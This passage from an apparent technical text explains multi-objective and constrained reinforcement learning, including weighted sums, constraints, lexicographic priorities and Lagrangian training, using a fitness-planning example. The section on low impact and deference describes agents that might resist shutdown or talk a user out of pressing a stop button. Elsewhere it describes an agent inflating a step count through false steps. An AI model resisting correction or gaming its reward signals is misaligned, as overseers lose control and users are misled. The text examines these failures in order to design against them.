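A single network can share what it learns across weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, call their version envelope Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning estimates, for each state and action, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. Their network takes the state and a set of weights ω as its input, and for each action it outputs a vector **Q** of such estimates, one per signal. Training proceeds as follows:

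1. Draw a set of weights ω at random at the start of an episode.
2. At each step, usually take the action whose estimates have the highest weighted sum under ω, and occasionally take a random one.
3. Store the state, the action, the whole reward vector and the next state.
4. Draw a batch of stored steps and a new batch of weights, and pair each step with each set of weights. This works because the stored rewards are still separate.
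5. For each pair, set a target: the reward vector plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Search for that estimate over all actions and all weights in the batch, but judge every candidate by the weights of the pair.
6. Adjust the network towards the targets, and repeat.

In symbols, the target for a step with reward **r** and next state s′ is

**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*, ω\*)

where a\* and ω\* are the action and the weights that make ω·**Q**(s′, a\*, ω\*) as large as possible. The dot stands for the weighted sum.

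The search over weights in step 5 is the new part. Suppose the network has already learned that Push is available from the next state for a weight of 0.8 on activity, but still predicts Rest for a weight of 0.6. A simpler method would use only the estimates for 0.6 and pick Rest, which is worth 4.6 at that weight. Envelope Q-learning also evaluates the vector it learned for 0.8. This vector is worth 6.4 at a weight of 0.6, so it becomes the target, and the agent doesn't have to discover Push again.

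Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update leads to the best value for every set of weights. The proof doesn't cover the approximations in the practical algorithm, which uses a neural network and searches only the weights in a batch. They compared envelope Q-learning with a similar network that lacks the wider search. On a task with six signals and 64 optimal policies, envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 for how completely and accurately it recovered the policies, against 0.914 for the simpler network. In the video game Super Mario Bros., its average utility was 321, against 163 for the simpler network, though the results varied widely over five runs.

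They also tested whether users could control the agent through the weights. In a restaurant-booking dialogue system, users could favour success or brevity, and the agent completed more bookings as the weight on success rose. In *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Friedman and Fontaine (2018) found similar behaviour when they gave the weights directly to the policy, a design that allows continuous actions such as acceleration. Their agent moved a particle to a target, trading time against fuel. It generally arrived sooner and burned more fuel as the weight on time rose. With all the weight on fuel, it should have stayed still, but it crept forward and used fuel, so this kind of control may be least reliable at extreme weights.

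Inferring the weights worked less well than setting them. Yang and colleagues gave their Super Mario agent a single score that depended on just one of five signals, and had it infer the weights over 100 episodes. In two of the five cases, it put the most weight on the wrong signal. In one of these, it weighted collecting coins more heavily than eliminating enemies, which was the actual goal.

A single network needs less training than one agent per weight, and the user can change her preferences without retraining it. But both approaches assume linear preferences, so neither will reliably offer Balance. A single network also has to represent behaviours as different as Push and Rest, so it may perform each less well than a specialised agent would.

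Recent results suggest that better networks can overcome this last problem. Štafa and colleagues tested Momba, a single weight-conditioned policy, on seven simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. It beat the runner-up, PGMORL, which trains separate policies, on both hypervolume and average utility. But PGMORL beat the older single-network algorithm on which Momba builds. The gain therefore came from the improved network design, not from sharing one network alone, and separate policies might benefit from the same improvements.

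Momba's largest improvement makes the agent harder to inspect, because its value network predicts the weighted return directly instead of estimating activity and recovery separately. Štafa and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the separate averages. Without that variant, the designer has to run the policy and measure each signal to see what a set of weights will produce.

### How the cost grows with more signals

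The number of training runs needed to cover a grid of weights grows quickly with the number of signals. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two signals need 11 runs, three need 66 and six need 3,003. Adding signals also tends to enlarge the Pareto front, because one policy dominates another only if it does at least as well on every signal.

A single network avoids the grid but still has more combinations to cover when there are more signals. Friedman and Fontaine's agent handled four signals, and they expected it to need more samples as signals were added. In Yang and colleagues' task, the number of signals stayed at six while the number of optimal policies rose from 32 to 128. Both networks they compared were close to perfect at 32 policies and clearly worse at 128, so the number of signals may be a poor guide to difficulty. A rival method that computes where the best policy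 changes as the weights vary was intractable above three signals.

Newer benchmark results are mixed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, found fairly stable performance as the number of objectives quadrupled. With 20 objectives, the agent still reached 0.89 on a measure of ordering after a million steps. But each objective in that test simply rose with its own product, and performance was stable only with a large enough network and enough training. Heart rate, sleep and activity affect one another, so a fitness agent would probably find 20 signals much harder. *One Model for All* (2026) reports that its controllable model beat a conventional agent with linear weights on the six-signal task that Yang and colleagues used. The comparison used hypervolume, so it is weak evidence about the moderate policies between the extremes.

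Computing time can be a barrier even with few signals. In tests by Štafa and colleagues, one method known for learning from little data took more than 120 hours to train for 300,000 steps. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) calls exact Pareto methods intractable for high-dimensional problems and describes weighted sums as efficient but liable to hide conflicts between objectives. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) offers a compromise that estimates which objectives help each other in training and groups those together. This may save a lot of computation, but a designer should check the groups before using them, because two signals that train well together may still belong to different people.

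### Average outcomes or the utility of each outcome

A user who wants balance might have a non-linear utility, such as the lower of her two scores:

u = min(activity, recovery)

When outcomes vary, the designer can apply the utility function u in two ways. She can average the returns first and apply u to the result, u(E[**G**]), where **G** is the vector of returns from one run. Or she can apply u to the returns from each run and then average, E[u(**G**)]. Hayes and colleagues call the first the scalarised expected returns and the second the expected scalarised returns. The two are equal when u is a weighted sum.

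For min(activity, recovery) they differ sharply. Suppose the user alternates between Push and Rest, and each week counts as one outcome.

| Schedule | Utility of the average | Average of the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Rest in alternate weeks | min(5.5, 5.5) = 5.5 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Balance every week | min(5, 5) = 5 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the utility of the average will alternate, although every week is badly unbalanced, while one that maximises the average utility will choose Balance.

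The right reading depends on how people experience the results. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can be late on some days provided she is usually on time, so only the average matters. If she pays a fine each time she is late, every journey counts separately. Similarly, a patient who will have a treatment once cares about her own outcome, not the average over many patients.

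For most safety concerns, the designer should therefore average the utility of each outcome. A Rest week does not undo an injury from a Push week, just as a dry year does not undo a flood. Averaging the signals first is suitable when harm depends on a long-run total, such as a building's annual emissions. The designer must also decide what counts as one outcome. If each outcome covers a fortnight instead of a week, alternating gives 11 for both signals and Balance gives 10, so alternating wins on both readings. The period should be short enough that a good stretch can't hide a harmful one.

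Both readings make learning harder. Q-learning relies on splitting a return into the current reward and the value of what follows. A non-linear utility doesn't split this way, so the agent again needs running totals of its rewards in its state. To update those totals, it must keep receiving rewards after training, as stated in the title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026). If a reward sensor breaks after deployment, the agent's behaviour can change immediately, even if it has stopped learning.

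Applying the utility to averages raises another difficulty, because the best action in one situation depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise in that run. A risky choice may be acceptable only because the agent is cautious elsewhere. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) tested a learner on a problem with random outcomes, where the average of one signal had to meet a threshold. The learner's estimate of the best policy kept changing during training, and separate runs could end with different policies. Methods that adjust the whole policy at once do not have to choose the best action for each situation separately, and can in principle optimise any utility.

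Averaging the utility of each outcome doesn't by itself make an agent cautious, because a rare disaster barely changes the average unless its utility is very low. Suppose a new plan scores 8 on both signals in 99 weeks out of 100 and causes an injury in the other. If the designer scores the week with the injury as 0, the plan averages 7.92 and easily beats Balance. She would have to score that week below −292 for the agent to prefer Balance.

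## Writing a concern as a limit, a priority or a target

A designer can build a concern into the training problem as a limit (how much recovery a week needs), a strict priority (recovery comes before activity) or a target (roughly how much of each a person wants). Many people could state a concern in one of these forms, but few could say whether a week with an injury should score −292 or −500.

### Maximising within limits

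The standard model for limits, or constraints, is the constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It keeps one reward and adds one or more costs, each with its own threshold. A cost can be anything the designer wants little of, such as collisions or lost sleep. The agent's problem is to

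maximise Vᵣ(π) subject to Vₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K

Here Vᵣ(π) is the expected return of policy π on the main reward, Vₖ(π) is its expected total of cost k, and dₖ is the highest total the designer will accept. A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return. A minimum can be written as a limit by reversing the signs, so "recovery of at least 4" becomes "minus recovery of at most −4".

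Suppose the fitness user sets that minimum and otherwise wants as much activity as possible. If the agent must settle on one plan, the limit excludes Push, and the agent chooses Balance because it gives more activity than Rest. No weight could select Balance. Raising the minimum also changes the plan in the order she would expect. Thresholds up to 1 give Push, those above 1 and up to 5 give Balance, and higher ones give Rest. Limits can reach every trade-off on the Pareto front, including those that a weighted sum misses (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025, *Position*).

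The answer changes if the agent may switch plans from week to week and only average recovery counts. Let p be the share of weeks on Push, with Rest in the others. Then

average recovery = 1p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p

average activity = 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

Average recovery stays at 4 or more as long as p is at most 2/3. The best policy is therefore Push in two weeks out of three and Rest in the third, which gives an average activity of 7. Mixing Push with Balance gives only 6.25. The best policy meets the limit exactly, even though the user's recovery score is 1 in most weeks. If the limit applies to every week instead of the average, the agent can't recommend Push, so it recommends Balance, with an activity of 5.

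Mixtures like this are common in constrained problems. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a constrained Markov decision process, unlike an ordinary one, may have no deterministic optimal policy.

### Averages, worst cases and single moments

Several options lie between a limit on the average and a limit on every week. The table shows the most active policy each allows if the agent may mix the three plans.

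| Limit on recovery | How often the agent can use Push | Average activity | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 4 | 2 weeks in 3 | 7 | 4 |
| At most 10% of weeks fall below 4 | 1 week in 10 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| The worst 10% of weeks average at least 4 | 1 week in 40 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Every week reaches 4 | Never | 5 | 5 |

A limit on the probability of a breach is also called a chance constraint. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes this kind of measure as particularly useful when failure is clear-cut, as when a robot hits an obstacle. But it does not account for the size of the breach. If Push scored −100 for recovery instead of 1, the user could still spend one week in ten on it.

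Conditional value at risk accounts for how bad the worst cases are by averaging over them, such as over the worst 10 per cent of weeks. Chow and colleagues tested limits of this type on choosing personalised advertisements, where they kept worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target.

A policy can stay within a limit on average cost and still far exceed that limit in its worst episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes average four times the budget.

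They then measured this tail for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. In the worst tenth of episodes, costs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only one combination of algorithm and task stayed within the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, and its worst tenth still averaged 139. That algorithm had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 where other algorithms reached about 25. These algorithms are designed to limit average cost, so it is unfair to fault them for the tail, but most of them exceeded the budget on average as well.

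The strictest limits apply at every step or to every state the agent enters. A weekly limit on recovery allows the user to be exhausted on Tuesday if she has recovered by Sunday, while a daily one doesn't. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common forms of limit, including some whose threshold varies over time, as a speed limit does along a road. They also show how to turn a cap on the total in every episode into a cap on each step. The agent tracks how much of the total is left and never uses more than that in one step. A building agent with 20 units of energy left for the day can use at most 20 in the next hour.

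Some limits are hard to train for directly, such as a requirement that the agent enter a dangerous state in at most 1 per cent of episodes. The designer can instead limit the average number of visits to dangerous states to 0.01 per episode. The probability of at least one visit can't exceed the average number of visits, so any policy that meets the substitute also meets the original limit. But the substitute may be too strict. An agent that makes ten such visits in one episode out of every thousand is already at the substitute's limit, although it enters a dangerous state in only 0.1 per cent of episodes.

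Stricter limits usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, and sometimes they eliminate nearly all of it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger limits on navigation among dense hazards, and the return collapsed before the worst episodes met the limit. On two simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst episodes within the limit without the return collapsing. They tentatively suggest that an agent can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

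As with utilities, a limit on the total suits harm that builds up over time, but preventing injury requires a weekly or daily limit, even if the user has to give up some activity.

### Setting a threshold

Some thresholds already exist, such as a legal ceiling or the load a bridge can carry, but most grounded signals have no such threshold. For example, there is no official minimum recovery score for an amateur runner, and the scale probably varies by watch manufacturer.

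Roy and colleagues avoid the problem of units by counting events. Their cost is 1 at any step where the agent behaves in a specified way and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time the agent spends behaving that way. A video-game designer can then keep a character's time in lava below 1 per cent without knowing the scale of the main reward. The fitness user might accept less than six hours' sleep on at most 5 per cent of nights. Such limits are easy to understand, but they ignore the size of each event, so a night without any sleep counts the same as one of five hours and fifty minutes.

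A designer can also train an agent without the limit, measure the quantity that the limit would cap, and use the result to choose the threshold. Roy and colleagues, who mention a research group that did this, see the extra stage as something to avoid. The result does show what is achievable, but it is poor evidence of what a person can tolerate, so the designer should use it to check a threshold she has chosen for another reason.

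The threshold in training may need to be stricter than the real one because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. A user who needs a recovery of 4 might have the agent train with a limit of 4.5 and accept a little less activity. There is some evidence that this works. Tetteh and Fleming found that, on the two running tasks, agents trained with a tighter budget could keep their worst episodes within the real one and still earn a good return.

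### When no policy meets every limit

Designers can easily write limits that conflict. If the fitness user asks for at least 6 on both scores, all three plans fail, and so does every mixture of them, because the two averages never add up to more than 11. The constrained model defines the best policy only among feasible ones, so it gives no answer here.

An impossible limit can also ruin training. Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, even though it couldn't avoid doing so. The training method kept increasing the penalty until the agent's performance collapsed. According to Ramirez and colleagues, a penalty that never stops growing is often a sign that the agent can't meet the limit. The penalty can also grow very large when a suitable policy exists but takes a long time to find.

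At least one requirement then has to be relaxed, and it matters who decides which. The designer can minimize the shortfall, in this case by mixing Push and Rest evenly, which averages 5.5 on both scores. She can keep the limit on recovery and accept an average activity of 5. Or she can show both results to the user and ask which they prefer. Roy and colleagues also cite a method that automatically softens a limit if the agent hasn't met it after a certain time. This keeps training going, but it would be dangerous for a limit on injuries unless the software also alerted somebody.

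Limits can cause trouble even when a good policy exists that meets all of them. Roy and colleagues imposed five at once on a game character, which had to stay on the ground most of the time, avoid lava, look at a marker, keep to a speed limit and maintain its energy. The agent could still do its task under any one of these limits, but under all five it met the limits without reaching its goal. It settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a limit. It recovered when they added a requirement to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. Doing nothing is often the easiest way to obey a long list of prohibitions, so the list should probably include a minimum level of task performance.

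### Limits compared with penalties

The main alternative is a fixed penalty, which subtracts each cost from the reward with a weight the designer chose beforehand. This is again a weighted sum, with some negative weights. Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find good weights. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping enough energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

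| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

When the restrictions were written as limits and reaching the goal was added as a requirement, an agent in the same arena satisfied all five restrictions in a single setting. Another agent satisfied four in a much larger simulated world, though it needed up to 50 million steps. The comparison slightly favors limits, because a finer grid might have found suitable penalty weights, and the limits needed new training techniques with their own settings. But with limits, the designers didn't have to guess how much progress should offset a second in lava.

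Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties in deep learning in general. They accept that the right fixed weight works for convex problems, roughly those where the trade-off curve has no dents. But problems involving neural networks are rarely convex, and checking the curve near the threshold would mean solving the constrained problem first. For example, suppose the task is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below some threshold. With a penalty weight under 1, the best x is π/2, which breaks the limit. With a weight over 1, it is 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos(x) as large as it can be. The fitness user saw the same kind of jump after turning down the weight on activity, when the recommendation went straight from Push to Rest.

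Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to 70 per cent. The 14 smallest left it at 54 per cent or below, and the other six pushed it to 75 per cent or above. When the software instead adjusted the weight during training, it hit the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes tried. This method reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They admit that a finer search might well find a fixed weight that works. Neither example involves an agent acting in an environment, so they are only indirect evidence for reinforcement learning.

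The argument about accountability may matter more. A limit sets a level that anyone can check the result against. If a company lowers the minimum recovery in its fitness app from 4 to 3, an outsider can see what has changed. Lowering a penalty weight from 0.8 to 0.6 may affect users just as much, but it looks like routine tuning.

### What limits ignore

Ramirez and colleagues confine their case to non-negotiable requirements. They think a penalty may be better for soft preferences and for proxies without a clear threshold. That is a big exception for grounded rewards, since step counts, resting heart rate and most other everyday signals are proxies of this kind.

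A limit also imposes a sharp cutoff on a harm that changes gradually. A recovery score of 3.9 is scarcely worse than 4.1, but if the weekly limit falls between them, the agent must reject 3.9 just as firmly as a score of 1. A limit on the average has the opposite fault, because it allows any number of small breaches if better weeks make up for them.

The agent gets no credit for recovery above the threshold. Suppose two plans both meet it, one scoring 5 for activity and 9 for recovery, the other 5.1 and 4. The agent will choose the second, giving up five points of recovery for a tenth of a point of activity. Because activity tends to rise as recovery falls, the agent will usually end up close to the limit, so a designer who meant to set a bare minimum has in effect chosen roughly how much recovery the plan will provide.

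As one partial remedy, the designer can both limit recovery and give it a small weight in the reward. At 0.1 per point, the plan with a recovery of 9 earns 5.9 and the other earns 5.5, so the agent takes the extra recovery when it gives up little other reward to get it.

She can also tell the user how much activity they give up to meet the limit. If the limit applies to the average and the agent may mix plans, the user gives up one point of activity for each extra point of recovery. Many training methods already estimate this trade-off as a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the agent breaks a limit and falls while the agent does better than the limit requires. Knowing the trade-off helps the user decide whether 4 is the right number.

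### Strict and thresholded priorities

A strict priority order applies limits one after another, and derives each threshold from the best that the agent can achieve. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by elimination. Start with all policies. Keep those that come within a tolerance ε₁ of the best possible return on the most important signal. Among these, keep the ones within ε₂ of the best remaining return on the next signal, and so on down the list:

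Πᵢ = the policies π in Πᵢ₋₁ for which (best Vᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ

Here Πᵢ is the set of policies left after round i, and Vᵢ is the return on signal i.

If the fitness agent ranks recovery first with no tolerance, it recommends Rest. Activity never affects the choice because no other option ties with Rest on recovery. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) notes that a lower-ranked criterion is useful only if the main one has several solutions, and proposes counting the more important signal only up to a critical level.

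In one example, an ass stands between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, a thief may take the other, so it stays where it is and starves. A better rule is to eat enough to stay alive and, within that limit, to lose as few plates as possible. Food beyond what the ass needs to survive adds no value, so all policies that keep it alive tie on food, and the best of them is the one that loses the fewest plates. This combination of a threshold and a priority order is called thresholded lexicographic ordering, as in the title of *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

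A new option can have quite different effects depending on the rule. Suppose the fitness agent discovers a fourth plan, Spa, which scores 0 for activity and 12 for recovery.

| Rule for recovery | Choice before Spa | Choice after Spa |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of at least 4 | Balance | Balance |
| Strict priority, no tolerance | Rest | Spa |
| Priority with a tolerance of 5 | Balance | Rest |
| Priority that counts recovery up to 4 | Balance | Balance |

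Under the rule with a tolerance, Spa raises the best possible recovery to 12, so only plans that score 7 or more remain. The user moves from Balance to Rest because of Spa, a plan she will never follow. She could reasonably find this baffling, so a fixed threshold is better for controllability.

A thresholded priority also works when the threshold is out of reach. If the user demands a recovery of 15, an ordinary limit leaves the agent without a feasible policy. Under the priority rule, the agent picks the plan with the most recovery. But activity then has no effect on the choice, so an unreachable threshold turns the rule back into a strict priority.

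Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge, one of which includes the method of Gabor and colleagues as a special case. They also define a weaker, local kind of optimality, in which the agent's policy only has to do as well as similar policies. This standard is more realistic for neural networks, which training adjusts in small steps, but a very different policy could still do better on the top priority.

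Gabor and colleagues prove that for certain finite problems, where the designer can evaluate each criterion separately, an optimal policy exists that needs neither memory nor randomness. To fit the Buridan's ass problem into this framework, they cap the value of food at the critical amount at every step, which makes the rule stricter than intended. Suppose an action leads to either 6 or 2 units of food, with equal chances, and the critical amount is 4. The average is 4, which is enough. With the cap, the 6 counts only as 4, so the average falls to 3 and the action looks inadequate. Any policy that passes this test also satisfies the original requirement, but the agent may reject the best policy.

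### Low impact and deference

A priority order is appealing for safety because no amount of task reward can outweigh a breach of a higher-ranked concern. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues apply multi-objective learning to side effects. A low-impact agent considers how its actions might change its surroundings and avoids unacceptable changes.

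Their measure of impact is potential-based. In such a measure, each state s of the environment has a number Φ(s), its potential, and the impact of a step is the resulting change in potential. If we leave out discounting, the steps of an episode add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

so only the first and last states count. A robot that moves a vase out of its way and later puts it back has no net impact.

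With a thresholded priority, the agent first keeps its impact within an acceptable amount and then does its task as well as it can. A threshold of zero would often rule out the task, because a robot can't tidy a room without changing it. The threshold also protects only what the potential includes. For example, a robot that drains and refills an aquarium has no measured net impact unless the potential includes the fish.

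*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference to people above the task reward. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. If deference and the task reward are combined in an ordinary weighted sum, an agent may gain by resisting shutdown when the task reward is large enough. Ranking deference strictly first removes this incentive because no task reward can outweigh it.

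A weighted sum gives the same ranking as a strict priority only in special cases. To put deference ahead of the task, the designer needs an upper limit on the task reward and a minimum penalty for any failure to defer. If the task reward is at most 10 and the smallest penalty is 0.01, any weight above 1,000 on deference puts it first.

However the designer builds the ranking, it protects only what the deference signal measures. If the signal records whether the agent stops when the user presses a button, the agent can score perfectly and still talk her out of pressing it. The ranking also needs some tolerance, because an agent's estimates are never exact and two equally deferential actions will rarely tie. Otherwise, tiny errors in the estimates would decide nearly every choice and the task would hardly ever count. But a tolerance may lead the agent to accept a small loss of deference for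 a better result on the task, so the designer has to be sure that small losses don't add up.

### Target ranges

Limits and priorities usually leave at least one signal for the agent to push as high as it can. With a target range, the agent loses reward for overshooting as well as for falling short. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö proposed in 2024 to model such ranges on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other quantities at healthy levels. In a simple version, the reward is

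r = −(distance of activity from its range)² − (distance of recovery from its range)²

If both ranges run from 4 to 6, Balance earns 0. Push is 4 points over on activity and 3 short on recovery, so it earns −(16 + 9) = −25, and Rest earns the same. Because the distances are squared, the agent gains most by correcting whichever signal is furthest out of range. Starting from Push, the first extra point of recovery adds 5 to the reward and the third adds only 1.

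Target ranges reduce the incentive to exploit a signal. Once the user's activity score is within its range of 4 to 6, the agent gains nothing by putting her on a bumpy bus so that the step counter records the jolts as steps, and it loses reward if those false steps push her score above 6. But while her score is below 4, the agent still earns as much reward from a false step as from a real one.

This design assumes that the designer knows the range and that more isn't better beyond it. That is plausible for sleep or room temperature but not for lives saved in a hospital, where a reward that keeps rising, perhaps more slowly, makes more sense. The range may also need to change, because a runner's healthy level of activity before a race would be far too much after an operation. If the range is too narrow, the agent may put a lot of effort into correcting trivial deviations. An agent that must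 hold a room at exactly 21 degrees will probably use more energy than one that can let it drift between 20 and 22.

The period matters here too. The designer has to apply the formula to each week, because a week of Push followed by a week of Rest would earn a perfect 0 if averaged over a fortnight.

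## Training an agent to stay within its limits

Ordinary reinforcement learning can train directly on a target range because the range is part of the reward. A limit is separate from the reward, so an algorithm that only maximizes reward needs a way to account for it. The most common way is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's size during training.

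### An adjustable penalty

For the fitness agent, with a limit of at least 4 on average recovery, the method looks like this:

```
multiplier = 0
repeat:
    train the policy on: activity + multiplier × recovery
    measure the policy's average recovery
    shortfall = 4 − average recovery
    multiplier = max(0, multiplier + step × shortfall)
```

The multiplier can't go below zero, because a negative one would reward the agent for tiring the user out.

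Suppose the step is 0.1 and the agent always finds the best of its three plans for the current multiplier. Push is 3 points short of the limit, so each round of Push adds 0.3 to the multiplier. Rest is 6 points over, so each round of Rest subtracts 0.6.

| Round | Multiplier | Push | Balance | Rest | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | Push |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 4 | Push |
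| 3 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 7 | Push |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10 | Push |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 11 | 13 | Rest |
| 6 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 7 | Push |
| 7 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10 | Push |
| 8 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 11 | 13 | Rest |

The agent never picks Balance. After the first Rest, it repeats Push, Push, Rest indefinitely. Each cycle averages 7 for activity and 4 for recovery, which is the best any mixture of plans can do under a limit on the average. But no single round gives this result. The designer is left with Push if training stops after round 7 and Rest if it stops after round 8.

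This happens because the method still uses a weighted sum, but with a weight that changes. A multiplier of 0.9 ranks the plans as a weight of about 0.53 on activity would, and a multiplier of 1.2 ranks them as a weight of about 0.45 would. As the multiplier rises and falls, the equivalent weight crosses 0.5 and the choice switches between Push and Rest. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but the agent still can't reach a plan that no weight selects.

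A smaller step doesn't stop the cycle. With a step of 0.01, the agent picks Push for 34 rounds before its first Rest and then repeats the same pattern. With a step of 1, it alternates between Push and Rest. It then averages 5.5 on both scores and gives up more activity than the limit requires, and the floor at zero cancels half of the credit for the extra recovery.

### When a penalty can replace a limit

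The method would be hopeless if no multiplier corresponded to the limit. To check, let d(λ) be the highest score any plan can get when the multiplier is λ and only recovery above or below 4 counts:

d(λ) = the largest value of activity + λ × (recovery − 4)

If a policy meets the limit, the second term can't be negative, so the policy's score is at least its activity. d(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the activity possible within the limit. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes this bound as low as possible. For the fitness agent, that multiplier is λ = 1, which gives a bound of 7.

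The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the highest activity the agent can achieve within the limit. If the agent may mix plans, it can achieve 7, so the gap is zero. If it must choose one plan, the best is Balance, with an activity of 5, so the gap is 2.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for any constrained Markov decision process that meets three conditions. The rewards must be bounded, some policy must meet every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the agent must be free to use any policy, including randomised ones.

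Their proof uses the frequency with which each combination of state and action occurs under a policy, with later occurrences discounted. The return on any signal is a weighted sum of these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy that produces it. The trade-off curve between reward and limit therefore never bends inward, even though the return is not a convex function of the policy.

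A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can match any policy to within an error of ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99. They concede that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Their convergence result also assumes that training gets close to the best policy for each multiplier, which is hard to check in practice.

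They tested the theory on a grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer one over a safe bridge. The agent was required to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When the software computed the best route exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. It closed more slowly when the agent made only one small policy update per round. The agents with the coarsest policies, which had to behave the same way throughout each large block of the grid, never learned a successful route.

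The result also assumes a single environment, even if the agent doesn't know its dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must cope with the worst case. The gap is greater than zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants a recovery limit to hold for every plausible user therefore can't rely on the theorem.

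### Keeping the multiplier after training

Even a zero gap guarantees only that the best multiplier gives the right value, not the right policy. At λ = 1, Push, Rest and every mixture of the two tie at 7, so an agent maximizing the reward has no reason to use Push exactly two weeks out of three.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a base and two sites. From the base, the agent has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can do this by tossing a coin at every step. But if both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can, and if one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at the corresponding site forever. If both equal 1, every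 policy earns the same reward.

Their remedy is to include the multipliers in the state. During training, one policy learns to act for many different multipliers, much as a single network can learn to act for many different weights. After deployment, the software keeps measuring the limited signals and updating the multipliers, and the agent changes its behaviour accordingly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those for zero duality gap, the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step and B is the largest shortfall or surplus. The fitness agent could therefore lose up to 1.8 points of activity, although it loses nothing in the long run in the example above.

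They also trained an agent to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

A fitness agent built this way would cycle through Push, Push and Rest by design, using the multiplier to track the user's accumulated shortfall in recovery. This works better for a monthly energy budget than for a person who might get injured in the second week of Push. Like an agent that keeps running totals, it also needs its sensors after training. If the watch reports a recovery of 4 when the true figure is 1, the agent keeps recommending Push.

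A designer could instead save the policies from many rounds of training and pick one at random each time. This also gives the right average, but storing hundreds of neural networks is rarely practical. Or she could leave an ordinary Lagrangian agent learning after deployment, but it would respond slowly. In a test by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, such an agent took about 8,000 more short episodes to change its behaviour after the multiplier passed the switching point, and the shortfall kept growing during that time.

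### Damping the multiplier

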